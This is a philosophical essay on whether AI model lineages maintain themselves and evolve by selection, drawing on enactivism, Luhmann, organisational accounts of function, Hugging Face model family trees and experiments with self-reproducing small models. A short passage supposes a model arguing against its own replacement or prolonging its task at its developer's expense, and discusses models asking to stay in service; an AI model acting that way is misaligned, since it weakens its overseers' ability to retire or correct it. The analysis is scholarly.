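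These techniques let existing models enable the training of new ones directly, not only by earning money to fund it. That makes the loop tighter, and it looks a little more like metabolism. Even so, people write the principles, choose the teacher, buy the chips and start the training. Lathes have long cut parts for new lathes, but engineers do not regard lathes as producing themselves. A lineage of models would be different if its models organised the production as well as contributing to it. Hintze got very small models to reproduce in experiments, but he concludes that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

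### Dependence on a host

A lineage depends heavily on machines and people outside it, so someone might object that it cannot be maintaining itself. Hintze answers a similar objection by pointing out that no known organism builds itself from nothing. People need amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Viruses evolve even though they need a host to supply their building blocks, metabolism and copying machinery.

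Hintze defends the idea that language models could meet a Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction with inherited variation. The virus is a good example for that purpose but much less useful to an enactivist, because the infected cell makes the new viruses and a virus between hosts maintains nothing. If AI lineages are like viruses, they might be able to evolve without being autonomous.

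Amino acids are the better comparison for defending a lineage's autonomy. People take in the amino acids they cannot make and build their own proteins from them. A system can depend on outside supplies and still maintain itself, provided it does enough of the building. By that standard, the problem is that a lineage's models do little of the building, though Anthropic's figures suggest that their share is growing.

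A lineage also differs from a virus in how it gets its host to cooperate. A virus takes over a cell's machinery and gives nothing in return, whereas a developer pays its suppliers and employees and gives its customers something they want. Their cooperation is easier to obtain than a cell's but also easier to lose, since any of them can take their time or money elsewhere.

### A bakery does the same

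A bakery sells bread, spends the income on flour and rent, and bakes more bread. Each process enables the next, and each would soon stop without the others. If this is enough for autonomy, then AI lineages are autonomous, but so is every small business.

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a computational system can meet the criteria of classical enactivism, which they take to be operational closure and structural determinism (roughly, that a system's own structure determines how it changes). Their example is a physically built Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They add briefly that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. A reader could take this as support for artificial autonomy or as a sign that the criteria are too easy to meet.

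The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied autopoiesis to the economy as a whole in *La economía de la sociedad como sistema autopoiético* (2013), the Spanish translation of a 1984 article. He argued that the economy consists of payments. People can pay only with money they have received from earlier payments, and each payment enables the recipient to pay somebody else. The economy is closed in its operations in this sense. Since a payment is over as soon as it happens, the economy has to keep renewing itself, and it would cease to exist as a distinct system if payments stopped. It is also open to its surroundings, because people pay only when they have a reason, and the reasons ultimately come from outside the economy, for example from the need for food.

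Luhmann's account of profit describes AI developers rather well. A payment ordinarily gives someone else the ability to pay, but a company that seeks profit spends money so that its own ability to pay returns, preferably increased. Anthropic buys chips to receive larger payments later, most of which it will spend on more chips. On this account, however, it is the economy that maintains itself, rather than the AI lineage, whose earnings are a small part of a much longer cycle of payments.

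Luhmann also denied that the economy has a goal. If it had one, its operations would stop once the goal was reached, whereas payments only lead to more payments. Companies have goals, but each goal organises a single episode, after which the company must again be able to pay. Enactivists attribute purpose to this kind of circular process. The disagreement is partly verbal, because by a goal Luhmann meant an end state. He deliberately set aside the older, Kantian idea of purpose, which concerns how parts work together in a whole, and which Weber and Varela wanted to revive. His example is still awkward for enactivists, because if circular dependence were enough for purpose in their sense, they would have to say that the economy has purposes of its own, apart from those of the people in it.

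Varela himself held that social systems could be autonomous but never autopoietic. Autopoiesis requires a system to produce its own components, and he thought it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as producing components. Whitaker (1995) collected his statements on the subject in *The Observer*, an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis. Varela went further in a 1994 preface, quoted in Sáez Rubilar's *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*. He called it an abuse of language to replace the cell's network of production with "interactions between people" and its membrane with the edge of a human group, and he named Luhmann as an example.

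Sáez Rubilar contrasts this with the view of Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist who advised the Chilean government in the early 1970s. Beer thought any social institution was autopoietic because it survived and could change its whole appearance and apparent purpose while doing so. An AI lineage would easily meet this standard, since its models, products and sometimes underlying technology change while it continues. A football club that had changed its players, ground and owner would also meet it.

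Varela's position is more convincing, and it isn't biased towards carbon-based life. According to Varela (1997), a definition of life should not mention particular materials, because it should cover living systems on other planets and any that people may one day create. But it must also be concrete enough for us to see the process at work in actual living things. The description of a lineage as autopoietic doesn't meet this second requirement. Unlike a cell, a lineage has no obvious components or boundary. Its components might be models, payments or employees, and its boundary might be a set of files, a company's premises or a brand name.

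Varela's view still permits the weaker claim that a lineage is autonomous. On that view, a bakery, an economy and an AI lineage can all count as autonomous, as a candle flame does. An enactivist can accept this and still deny that they have purposes, arguing that purposes require adaptivity as well as autonomy.

### Who notices trouble?

When a model loses customers, the developer runs fewer instances of it, but each instance works as it did before, and nothing in the model detects the loss. The developer's employees look at the usage figures, decide what has gone wrong, and then cut the price, improve the product or hurry to finish a successor. A model lineage therefore seems to be like a kitten whose mother keeps it warm, since others do the work of maintaining it.

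Someone who thinks the lineage maintains itself could reply that organisms also detect things through their parts. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, molecules on its surface detect the sugar and other molecules pass on the signal. None of these molecules has any notion of the bacterium's welfare, yet we say that the bacterium responds. Perhaps a developer's employees play the same role in the lineage.

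The trouble with this reply is that employees have purposes of their own. Whitaker reports that Maturana and Varela wrote in 1987 that an organism's components have very little autonomy, while the members of a human society have a great deal. Whitaker also discusses the sociologist Peter Hejl, who pointed out that people take part in several social systems at once and can withdraw from any of them. A baker who notices falling sales may improve the bread or may close the shop and retire, whereas a bacterium's receptors have no ability to withdraw from their role in keeping it fed.

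Employees who notice trouble in an AI lineage respond according to the interests of the company, their own careers and perhaps the public good. These interests often favour keeping the lineage going, but they can favour ending it. A developer that could make more money by licensing a rival's models might reasonably adapt by ending its own lineage. If employees protect the lineage only when doing so serves some other purpose, the norm they are following isn't the lineage's own.

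Models may take over some of the work of detecting threats to their lineage. If Claude leads a project to find out why customers dislike the current Claude, part of the lineage is detecting such a threat and helping to respond. This would be a step towards adaptivity, though for now Claude would do it because somebody assigned the task, and people could reassign it the next day. An agent that paid its own server bills could detect a threat more directly, from its falling balance.

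Some researchers want to build such conditions into artificial systems on purpose. *OpenLife* (2026), a project on language-model agents as a form of artificial life, takes from enactivism the idea that an autonomous agent helps keep itself in existence through its own activity. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) goes further and makes precariousness a condition that engineers can build in and inspect. By its definition, a system has synthetic linguistic agency only if it is embodied, takes part in language and is precarious, all within one continuous history. Agents that use language strategically but have no body meet only the language condition, while artificial models of autopoiesis meet only the other two.

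A commercial lineage has plenty of language, and the market makes it precarious in a loose sense, though nobody designed it to be. On present evidence, its need to earn money counts as self-maintenance only in the weak sense that a bakery's does.

| Condition | Does a commercial lineage meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operational closure | Met | Each process enables another, as long as rivals keep releasing better models |
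| Precariousness | Partly met | Service would end without customers, but investors can postpone this for years |
| Producing its own components | Partly met | Models write code and training data, but people direct the work and supply the rest |
| Producing its own boundary | Not met | People make and maintain the files and machines |
| Adaptivity | Not met | People notice trouble and respond, by standards that can favour ending the lineage |

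## Is it the model, the lineage or the company that maintains itself?

The loop that keeps AI models in service involves servers, offices and bank accounts, so it isn't obvious what it maintains. The smallest candidate is an instance, a single running copy of a model. The others are the model's weights, the assistant that users know by a name such as Claude, the lineage, the developer, and the whole system of people and machines in the loop.

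One way to compare the model, the lineage and the company is to imagine removing each one. If something maintains itself through a loop, the loop should stop when that thing disappears, and the thing should end when the loop stops. A bacterium meets both conditions because it and its metabolism depend on each other to continue.

| Candidate | If it disappears, does the loop stop? | If the loop stops, does it end? |
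|---|---|---|
| Instance | No, because another copy takes the next request | Yes, but it would have ended with its task anyway |
| Weights of one model | Only if the developer has nothing else to sell | No, because the file remains |
| Named assistant | Probably not, if the same models return under another name | Its service ends, but someone could reuse the name |
| Lineage | Not if the developer can switch to another company's models | Yes, as a line of models in service |
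| Developer | Usually, unless somebody else takes over its models | Yes, unless it has another business |
| People and machines together | Yes | Yes |

### What can survive without what

Developers can often do without a whole model, let alone an instance. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but kept releasing models in its Flash line.

The named assistant is harder to identify as a single thing. Claude has outlasted many of the models that have run under its name, and several models can share the name at once. But users don't always accept one model as a replacement for another. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, enough users objected that the company brought the model back. The assistant is a single thing mainly because the developer keeps using the name and trains each new model to have a similar character, much as Barandiaran and colleagues' clock is a single thing only for the people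 who tell the time by it.

Weights can outlast their developer's interest in them. OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2, a distant predecessor of its current models, in 2019, and anyone can still download them and run the model on an ordinary computer. GPT-2 does not maintain itself in this way, since it persists only because other people keep and run it. But published weights let outsiders build new models from old ones, so a lineage can branch outside the company that started it.

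Either a lineage or its developer can outlast the other. A developer could survive the end of its own lineage by licensing a rival's models instead. If the developer went bankrupt, another company could buy the weights and data, hire the researchers and continue the lineage. How much the two depend on each other also varies. Anthropic earns its money from Claude and would probably collapse without it, whereas Google earns most of its money from advertising.

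Only the combined system of people and machines clearly passes both tests, but it passes because we defined it to include everything in the loop. A bakery would also pass if we counted its customers and wheat farmers as parts of it. Enactivists expect an individual to create its own boundary, but we drew this one ourselves.

### What a model is for

Removing a part shows what depends on it, but not whether the part has a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, and philosophers disagree about why only the pumping is its function. Some say it is because pumping explains why past hearts were kept. Others look to what the heart now does for the body. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object to both views. They argue that history alone cannot show what a particular heart is doing now, and that defining function by present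 usefulness would count too many effects as functions, since almost any effect would help an animal in some situation.

They propose instead that a trait has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation that in turn maintains the trait. Pumping blood keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart in repair. The full definition has three conditions:

- The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
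- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system produces distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A candle flame maintains itself but does not meet the last condition. All its reactions contribute to a single pattern of burning, so nothing in the flame has a function.

Mossio and colleagues think that even a flame has a minimal kind of norm, because it must stay hot enough to burn or it will go out. Di Paolo would ask for more, since this norm doesn't make anything better or worse for the flame while it burns. Mossio and colleagues' organisational account is therefore easier to extend to companies than Di Paolo's, but a norm that even a flame can have is weaker evidence of purpose.

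The 2009 paper covers only living things, though it suggests that the account could also explain the functions of artefacts. In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) add that the account might apply to social organisations and their parts.

On this account, a Claude model in service fairly clearly has the function of earning revenue for Anthropic by answering customers. Claude brings in money that pays for salaries and computing, Anthropic trains and runs Claude, and other parts of the company, such as its sales staff, contribute in other ways. For an operator that rents Claude through the API, the same model is merely "useful", Mossio and colleagues' word for things like food and oxygen, which help maintain an organism that did not produce them. The distinction is a little blurred, because operators' payments help keep Claude running, but most operators are one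 customer among thousands.

A part can have a function without being indispensable. Nobody can live without a heart pumping blood, but people who lose their sight can find other ways of getting around. Mossio and colleagues describe this as a shift to a different "regime of self-maintenance". A developer makes a similar shift when it retires one of several models and moves the customers to another. A start-up's only model is more like a heart. A retired model whose weights are merely stored has no present function, though on this account we can say it used to have one.

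Parts can also have several functions. A nose warms and moistens air, and also holds up glasses. Mossio and colleagues call warming air its primary function, because it belongs to the simplest organisation that could maintain a nose. Claude was earning revenue before it wrote much of Anthropic's code, so by the same reasoning earning revenue is its primary function and coding is a secondary one.

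All this makes a model look more like an organ than an organism. A heart ought to pump because the body needs blood, and when the heart fails, the failure is bad for the body. The account doesn't give the heart a welfare of its own. Likewise, when Claude loses customers, it is Anthropic that runs short of money. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer can copy a model to serve thousands of operators at once. It is also doubtful that the company is an organism, because its employees are so independent.

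Something can be both an organism and a working part of a company. A sourdough bakery keeps a starter, a live culture of yeast and bacteria, and feeds it flour. The starter raises the bread, and sales of the bread pay for more flour, so the starter has a function in the bakery. An enactivist would say that each yeast cell also has purposes of its own, but that these come from its metabolism, so the cell would have them on a wild grape too. Showing that a model has a function in a company therefore leaves open whether it also has purposes of its own.

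### Earning money for a successor

Revenue from a model in service helps pay for its servers, but also for its replacement. The organisational account of function has a similar difficulty with sperm, which do nothing to keep the father alive. The philosopher Craig Delancey concluded that functions within a lifetime and functions across generations need separate definitions.

In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) reply that one definition is enough. They point out that nothing maintains itself in an instant. A person can survive only briefly without breathing but for days without food, so we have to watch for longer to see what the stomach contributes. During that time, the body replaces its materials, and over a lifetime it also changes shape. If every change produced a new system, no system would maintain itself. For the purpose of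 assigning functions, the earlier and later body are the same system because the earlier one passes its organisation to the later one through an unbroken material connection.

Parents and offspring are also connected in this way, because part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring. Saborido and colleagues conclude that parent and offspring together form an "encompassing system", which sperm help maintain as hearts help maintain a body. On this view, reproduction is self-maintenance over a longer period.

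A model whose revenue funds its successor would be helping to maintain an encompassing system of models, which seems to be what the lineage proposal needs. But Saborido and colleagues take from the philosopher James Griesemer the idea that reproduction involves a material connection, "a flow of matter", and not only the copying of form. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, it copies numbers from one set of chips to another. When it trains a new base from scratch, even the numbers are new. The people, buildings and machines that carry on from one model to the next make up the company. By this criterion, it is the company that maintains itself, and the models are parts it replaces.

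Starting from the whole system also rules out some things that only look like functions. Saborido and colleagues note that if a trait's function were whatever helped it to reproduce itself, cancerous growth might have to count as a function. Similarly, a model could spread through a company's products because users loved it, even if it cost more to run than it brought in. Its appeal would then help the model to spread without helping to maintain the company.

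Artiga and Martínez (2016), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that appealing to the encompassing system makes function depend on history again. Their example is donkey semen. A particular donkey's semen may help to produce the next donkey, but that can't explain why this semen exists. It exists because earlier semen produced earlier donkeys. The loop closes only if we include those earlier generations, and then the semen has a function because past semen helped donkeys to reproduce. This is how the historical theory explains function, and the organisational account was meant to improve on that theory.

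Artiga and Martínez argue that the only solution is to treat all the semen in a line of donkeys as one scattered object, an idea they call "outlandish". They also point out that hearts have helped to maintain the line. If the line determines the function of semen, there seems to be no good reason it shouldn't also determine the function of hearts, and then every function becomes historical.

The objection applies to models too. GPT-5 earned money for later models, but its own training depended on money that earlier models had attracted. No model is trained with money that it brought in itself. A company's models don't become a single self-maintaining thing just because people call them all "Claude" or "ChatGPT".

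Mossio and Saborido reply that a heart raises the same puzzle. The heart keeps the lungs going, and the lungs then keep a later stage of the heart going. We get a closed loop only if we treat both stages as the same heart and disregard the order of events. Mossio and Saborido do the same across generations. They insist that the encompassing system is a single organisation in which the same pattern of dependence recurs without a break, not a lineage of parents and offspring. A part's function then depends on its place in that pattern, so what it does now can count as much as what its predecessors did.

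This makes the organisational account more consistent, but it gives little support to the claim that AI lineages maintain themselves. The reply relies on an unbroken chain of dependence with a recurring pattern, and such chains are common. Selling each day's bread pays for the next day's flour, but nobody would conclude that the line of loaves maintains itself; if anything does, it is the bakery.

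A line of models differs from a line of loaves because later models can inherit improvements from earlier ones, and selection requires inheritance. If a lineage has purposes that its developer does not, those purposes probably come from a history of selection. In that case, Artiga and Martínez would be right about AI models, whether or not they are right about donkeys.

### People and machines as one individual

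Evolutionary biologists define an individual differently, as a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that selection can act on it as a whole. New individuals have sometimes formed from organisms that used to reproduce separately. Complex cells, for example, began when two ancient microbes joined. One gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

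The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* whether the growing dependence between humans and AI could have a similar result. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, they think AI systems already influence, among other things, people's choice of partner.

AI would be an unusual partner because people made it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces something that later becomes part of a new individual. He also describes how a product of the body can become a separate lineage, as with some contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, which began as cells in one animal and now spread from animal to animal. A model that is now more like an organ than an individual could therefore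 become an individual later.

Rainey distinguishes three ways in which AI could become involved in human evolution. Current language models broadly fit the first, which he calls "persistence without descent". Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models do not reproduce independently. They can change the conditions under which people evolve without forming a new individual with them. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own and then become partners of humans, as the two microbes did. In the third, which he considers the clearest candidate, children inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use. Each person and their AI system would then vary and reproduce as a unit.

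Rainey therefore treats what a customer sees as a series of models as one lasting system that changes. In an earlier draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he explained why this matters using a distinction from the biologist W. Ford Doolittle. Some systems outlast others because they are more durable, but selection can build up the traits of a human–AI combination only if the combination reproduces.

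Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and produce a company much like the first. Markets would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most faithful descendants. These companies would tend to select and keep people who followed the AI system's routines. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

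He calls this analysis speculative, and dependence alone would not make it true. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation. The dependence is also lopsided, since today's models would soon stop running without people, who managed without language models until a few years ago.

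Even if such a combination formed, it would be an individual only in the evolutionary sense and, like a virus, might not be autonomous.

### From the lineage to the instance

Even if a lineage had something at stake in its commercial success, an instance of one of its models might not. A person has a stake in staying alive, but the person's heart has no stake of its own. Enactivists would say that each cell in the heart does have one, but only because the cell has its own metabolism. Being part of a body doesn't give the cell a stake, and bodies routinely shed cells to stay healthy.

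Artiga and Martínez's point about semen is even harder to avoid for an instance. When an instance helps a student with an essay and the student renews a subscription, the money pays for later instances. The instance that helped has already ended, and it would have ended even if its advice had been bad. Nothing it did affected how long it lasted, so there is no loop of self-maintenance at the level of the instance.

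An instance could have a stake only if it ran long enough for its work to affect whether it continued. Some agents already come close to this, since an operator may let a successful agent work for days and stop one that is failing. The instance would also have to detect the risk of being stopped and change what it was doing in response. A language model could perhaps do this if its instructions said that the operator stops failing agents.

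The hardest requirement to meet is that the instance's success or failure matter by its own standard. An operator who stops a failing agent is applying the operator's standard, not the agent's. A rule that ends the agent does not make the agent's processes precarious, however long it runs, and the same is true of Di Paolo and Thompson's imagined "energy" score.

An instance might act to protect its lineage even if it has nothing at stake itself. A lawyer can fight to save a client from bankruptcy without losing anything if the client fails, and a model trained on human writing could similarly argue against its own replacement. Conversely, an instance that did have something at stake might care only about prolonging its current task, even if this cost the developer money and harmed the lineage.

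This gap makes Anthropic's interviews with models before their retirement hard to interpret. The instance that answers will end soon after the interview whether or not Anthropic retires the model, so if it asks for the model to stay in service, granting the request will not prolong its own existence. It might be expressing a preference on behalf of future instances, the weights or the character called Claude, or repeating what people tend to say when they face an ending. Anthropic would have to decide which before it could know what granting the request would achieve.

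## Do AI models evolve by selection?

Viruses evolve without maintaining themselves, so AI models might evolve even if only their developers maintain themselves. Evolution by natural selection requires very little, and the usual conditions do not mention genes, metabolism or even life. The best-known list comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works from a version that Lewontin gave in 1980:

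- *Variation.* The members of a population differ in their traits.
- *Heredity.* Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- *Differential success.* Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Lewontin's earlier list, from 1970, required success itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too strict. If tall people have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have.

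### Checking the conditions

Commercial models clearly vary. They differ in price, speed, tone and skill at coding, among other things.

They also differ in success. A model can succeed by staying in service or by having successors, but only successors count under the 1980 list. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available because people were attached to it, but staying available doesn't give a model successors. A developer whose latest model disappoints will usually train another, with investors' money if necessary, so a poor model may have as many successors as a good one. Success with customers affects reproduction mainly when a developer chooses which of several models to build on or runs out of money.

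The speed of reproduction also affects how common a type becomes. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one type every day and the other every two days. Every individual has two offspring, but after ten days a single fast splitter has 1,024 descendants and a slow one has 32. A developer that releases new generations of models quickly could gain a similar advantage.

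Godfrey-Smith also requires that a trait help cause the difference in success. A model may lose customers by accident, because a data centre failed. Or a chatty tone may spread only because the chatty model was also the cheapest, in which case the tone itself was not selected for.

Heredity is harder to judge, because it isn't obvious that models have parents. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from the idea that reproduction is the making of a new individual mainly by particular individuals of the same kind. He contrasts this with growth, the appearance of individuals that have no definite parents, and the making of artefacts. A fine-tuned model has a definite parent, whose weights it mostly keeps. A model that a developer trains from scratch, with data and methods from several predecessors, looks more like an artefact. Godfrey-Smith thinks reproduction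 comes in degrees, which fits this range of cases well.

He also discusses quaking aspens, in which hundreds of apparently separate trees may grow from one root system. Some biologists count the whole grove as one individual that has grown. By the same reasoning, when a developer starts another thousand instances of a model, the model has grown but not reproduced.

### What customers can do on their own

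The replicator equation describes how the shares of different variants change when some do better than others. A variant's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ wᵢ / w̄, where w̄ = Σ xⱼ wⱼ

Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, wᵢ is its fitness, and w̄ is the average fitness, weighted by share. Suppose models A and B start with 1,000 customers each and nobody new signs up. Every quarter A keeps 90 per cent of its customers and B keeps 80 per cent. These retention rates are their fitnesses, so the average fitness starts at 85 per cent. After one quarter, A's share is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.85, or about 53 per cent.

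| Quarters | Customers of A | Customers of B | A's share | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 900 | 800 | 53% | 85.3% |
| 4 | 656 | 410 | 62% | 86.2% |
| 8 | 430 | 168 | 72% | 87.2% |

A modest difference in retention makes A dominant within two years, even though both models are losing customers. But the average can never rise above 90 per cent, because A started at that level and neither model has changed. Customers have only sorted the existing models. Godfrey-Smith calls the biological equivalent "culling", as when a disease kills one type faster than another and neither reproduces. He regards culling as part of natural selection, but not sufficient alone.

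New customers would increase the number of copies of an AI model in use, but would not improve the model. Similarly, all Red Delicious apple trees are clones of one tree in Iowa, and growers don't improve the apple by planting more of them in place of other varieties.

Selection produces adaptation only if someone makes new variants from the successful models and repeats the process. A developer might fine-tune a model in five ways, find that one version keeps 93 per cent of its customers, and start the next round from that version. Small improvements could then build up into something that no single round would have produced. If the developer trained the next model from scratch instead, the developer would keep what it had learned about customers' tastes but lose whatever had made the earlier model popular without anyone knowing why.

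### Clear and marginal cases

Since populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes clear, or "paradigmatic", cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich apply his framework to AI in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that selection will make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions can hold but think AI development is far from a clear case.

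One reason is that clear cases of evolution by selection need copying that is very accurate but not perfect. Complex cells make at most about one mutation for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. When developers start a new instance of a model, they copy its weights exactly, which produces no variation. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases for the same reason. When developers train a new base model, they copy none of the old weights. Fine-tuning comes closest to the biological pattern because it changes a model while keeping most of what it was.

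Another reason is that AI developers borrow ideas from each other's products and publications. In clear cases of selection, traits pass from parents to offspring, so the family tree has separate branches. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection "loses traction" as borrowing entangles the lineages. This seems too strong as a general rule. Bacteria often exchange genes with unrelated bacteria, and antibiotic resistance spreads faster because of it. Borrowing does weaken the link between a trait and a particular lineage. If every rival can copy a popular feature within months, the feature will spread, but the lineage that had it first may gain very little.

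Boudry and Friederich's most important reason is that people direct the process. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, so they can make large, deliberate improvements, whereas biological evolution mostly takes small steps. People also decide which models to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this with the domestication of animals. Neither kind of direction violates Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random either, but he grants that selection may explain less when variation isn't random.

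The Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith also discusses, shows how much design can matter. It covers any trait that people can measure as a number, Z:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, Z) is the covariance between the trait and relative success, which is positive if models with more of the trait have more successors. E_w(ΔZ) is the average difference in the trait between models and their successors, weighted toward models with more successors.

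Suppose two models score 1 and 2 for flattery, an average of 1.5, and the more flattering one is more popular, so it has three successors while the other has one. If the successors were exact copies, the average would rise to 1.75. But if developers lower every successor's score by 0.25, the average remains 1.5. Customers select for flattery in both cases, but in the second the developers cancel the effect. Developers could also push a trait in a direction that customers neither reward nor punish, and the resulting trend would look like evolution by selection even though selection didn't cause it.

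*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) develops Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that clear cases of evolution by natural selection involve reproductive competition, in which one individual's success comes at another's expense. Competition between AI models only partly fits this description, because several developers can gain customers at once in a growing market. Developers compete more directly for the chips and investors' money they need to train successor models.

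Whether to call this process Darwinian depends partly on how broadly one defines the term, a point that *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes about cultural change. It matters more whether the comparison is useful. Selection is a good explanation of why some commercial models have more customers than others, but a poor one for most new abilities, which engineers set out to produce. It is most useful for explaining traits that nobody designed but that customers or developers happened to favour.

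### Inheritance among two million models

The best evidence on inheritance comes from models with published weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many records include the name of the model that the new one was made from, so the researchers could draw family trees. The descendants include fine-tuned models, compressed copies, small sets of additional weights, and mergers of several models.

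The family tree for one of IBM's Granite models has 147 members over five generations, and some other trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. The original Granite model had eighteen children, but only two of them had children of their own, so models evidently differ greatly in how many descendants they leave.

To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions, not their weights. Each record lists such things as a model's licence, languages and task. They turned each record into a list of numbers, v, with one number for each term. The number is higher if the term appears often in that record and lower if it is common across all records. The similarity of two models is then

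(v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

which is 1 if the two records use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. Two other measures gave the same overall pattern, as did a comparison of the longer documents, or "model cards", that accompany many models. For this analysis the researchers used only fine-tuned models, so that each had a single parent.

Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, which is the comparison needed to test Lewontin's heredity condition. But siblings were more alike than parents and children. Random changes would usually produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by both of their sets of changes, while a parent and child would differ by only one. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to change all of a model's children in the same direction.

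The individual traits support this. Of about 320,000 parent-child pairs of models, 15 per cent had different licences. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84 per cent of the changes went in the same direction, mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Some changes apparently breached the parent's terms. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes favoured English. The task changed in 23 per cent of cases.

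Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect developers' habits and market pressures, such as demand for English-language products. They may, but the trends are differences between parent models and their own children, which belong to the E_w(ΔZ) term of the Price equation. They don't show that English-only models had more descendants, so they are evidence of directed change rather than selection.

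These findings are also better evidence of how models are labelled than of how they behave, since a developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights. About 30 per cent of the derivative models have model cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", so sibling models may look alike partly because the same software wrote their descriptions. The study also leaves out closed models such as Claude, whose developers do not publish how much each model takes from its predecessor.

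### Language models that reproduce

People produce the next generation of models on Hugging Face, but language models did more of this work in the experiments that Hintze reported in November 2026. He considers five ways a model could reproduce. Other researchers had already shown that a model could copy its weights, and he tested the next three ways listed in the table.

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
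|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The exact weights | None | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| Writing a program that trains the offspring | The program's text | Errors in writing the text | Inherits mutations and improves under selection |
| Copying and altering the weights | The altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops varying, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching the offspring | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Copies the program well but the knowledge poorly |
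| Copying the weights, then fine-tuning on an inherited text | The weights and the text | Changes to the text | Not tested |

The program-writing method used tiny models, with at most about 1.2 million weights. When prompted, a model writes out a short program, which Hintze calls its genome. The program runs in a sealed computing environment and trains a new model to write out the same program, and the cycle repeats. Because the model chooses each character partly at random, it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original programs and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked its work.

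At first every mutation was fatal, since almost any change to the program stopped it from working. Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but ignores. In one offspring the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake. This showed that variation could pass down the generations.

To test selection, he started a population of 100 models from an ancestor that copied itself badly. Each model received the same computing budget, B. The environment deducted the amount used to train the model, C, and the rest went to producing offspring, which required R each. A working model therefore had (B − C)/R offspring, rounded down. The ancestor's training used 15.6 units of a budget of 40, and each offspring required 1, so it could have 24. Over 16 generations, the proportion of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations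 accounted for the improvement, and every working model in the last generation had both.

An earlier version of the experiment rewarded fast reproduction without checking whether the offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in one generation, and the population died out in the next. Businesses can make a similar mistake when they reward an early sign of success, such as sign-ups, that does not lead to lasting revenue.

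Selection could also produce a new skill. Hintze gave one lineage a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Its ancestor got 47.5 per cent of the trials right, about as well as chance. After 107 rounds of selection, its descendant got all of them right, using a memory of what it had already seen. This is adaptation in the full sense, though Hintze had designed the program to vary the part that played the game and leave most of the rest alone. In a lineage that carried 100 facts that did not affect its success, 26 of the facts had mutated after 300 rounds.

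Copying worked much less well when Hintze treated the weights as the genome. Most mutations with a visible effect damaged the copying program, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve survived because a change disabled the instruction to mutate. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving, since selection requires variation. Organisms face the same pressure to copy accurately but, unlike computers, cannot eliminate errors altogether.

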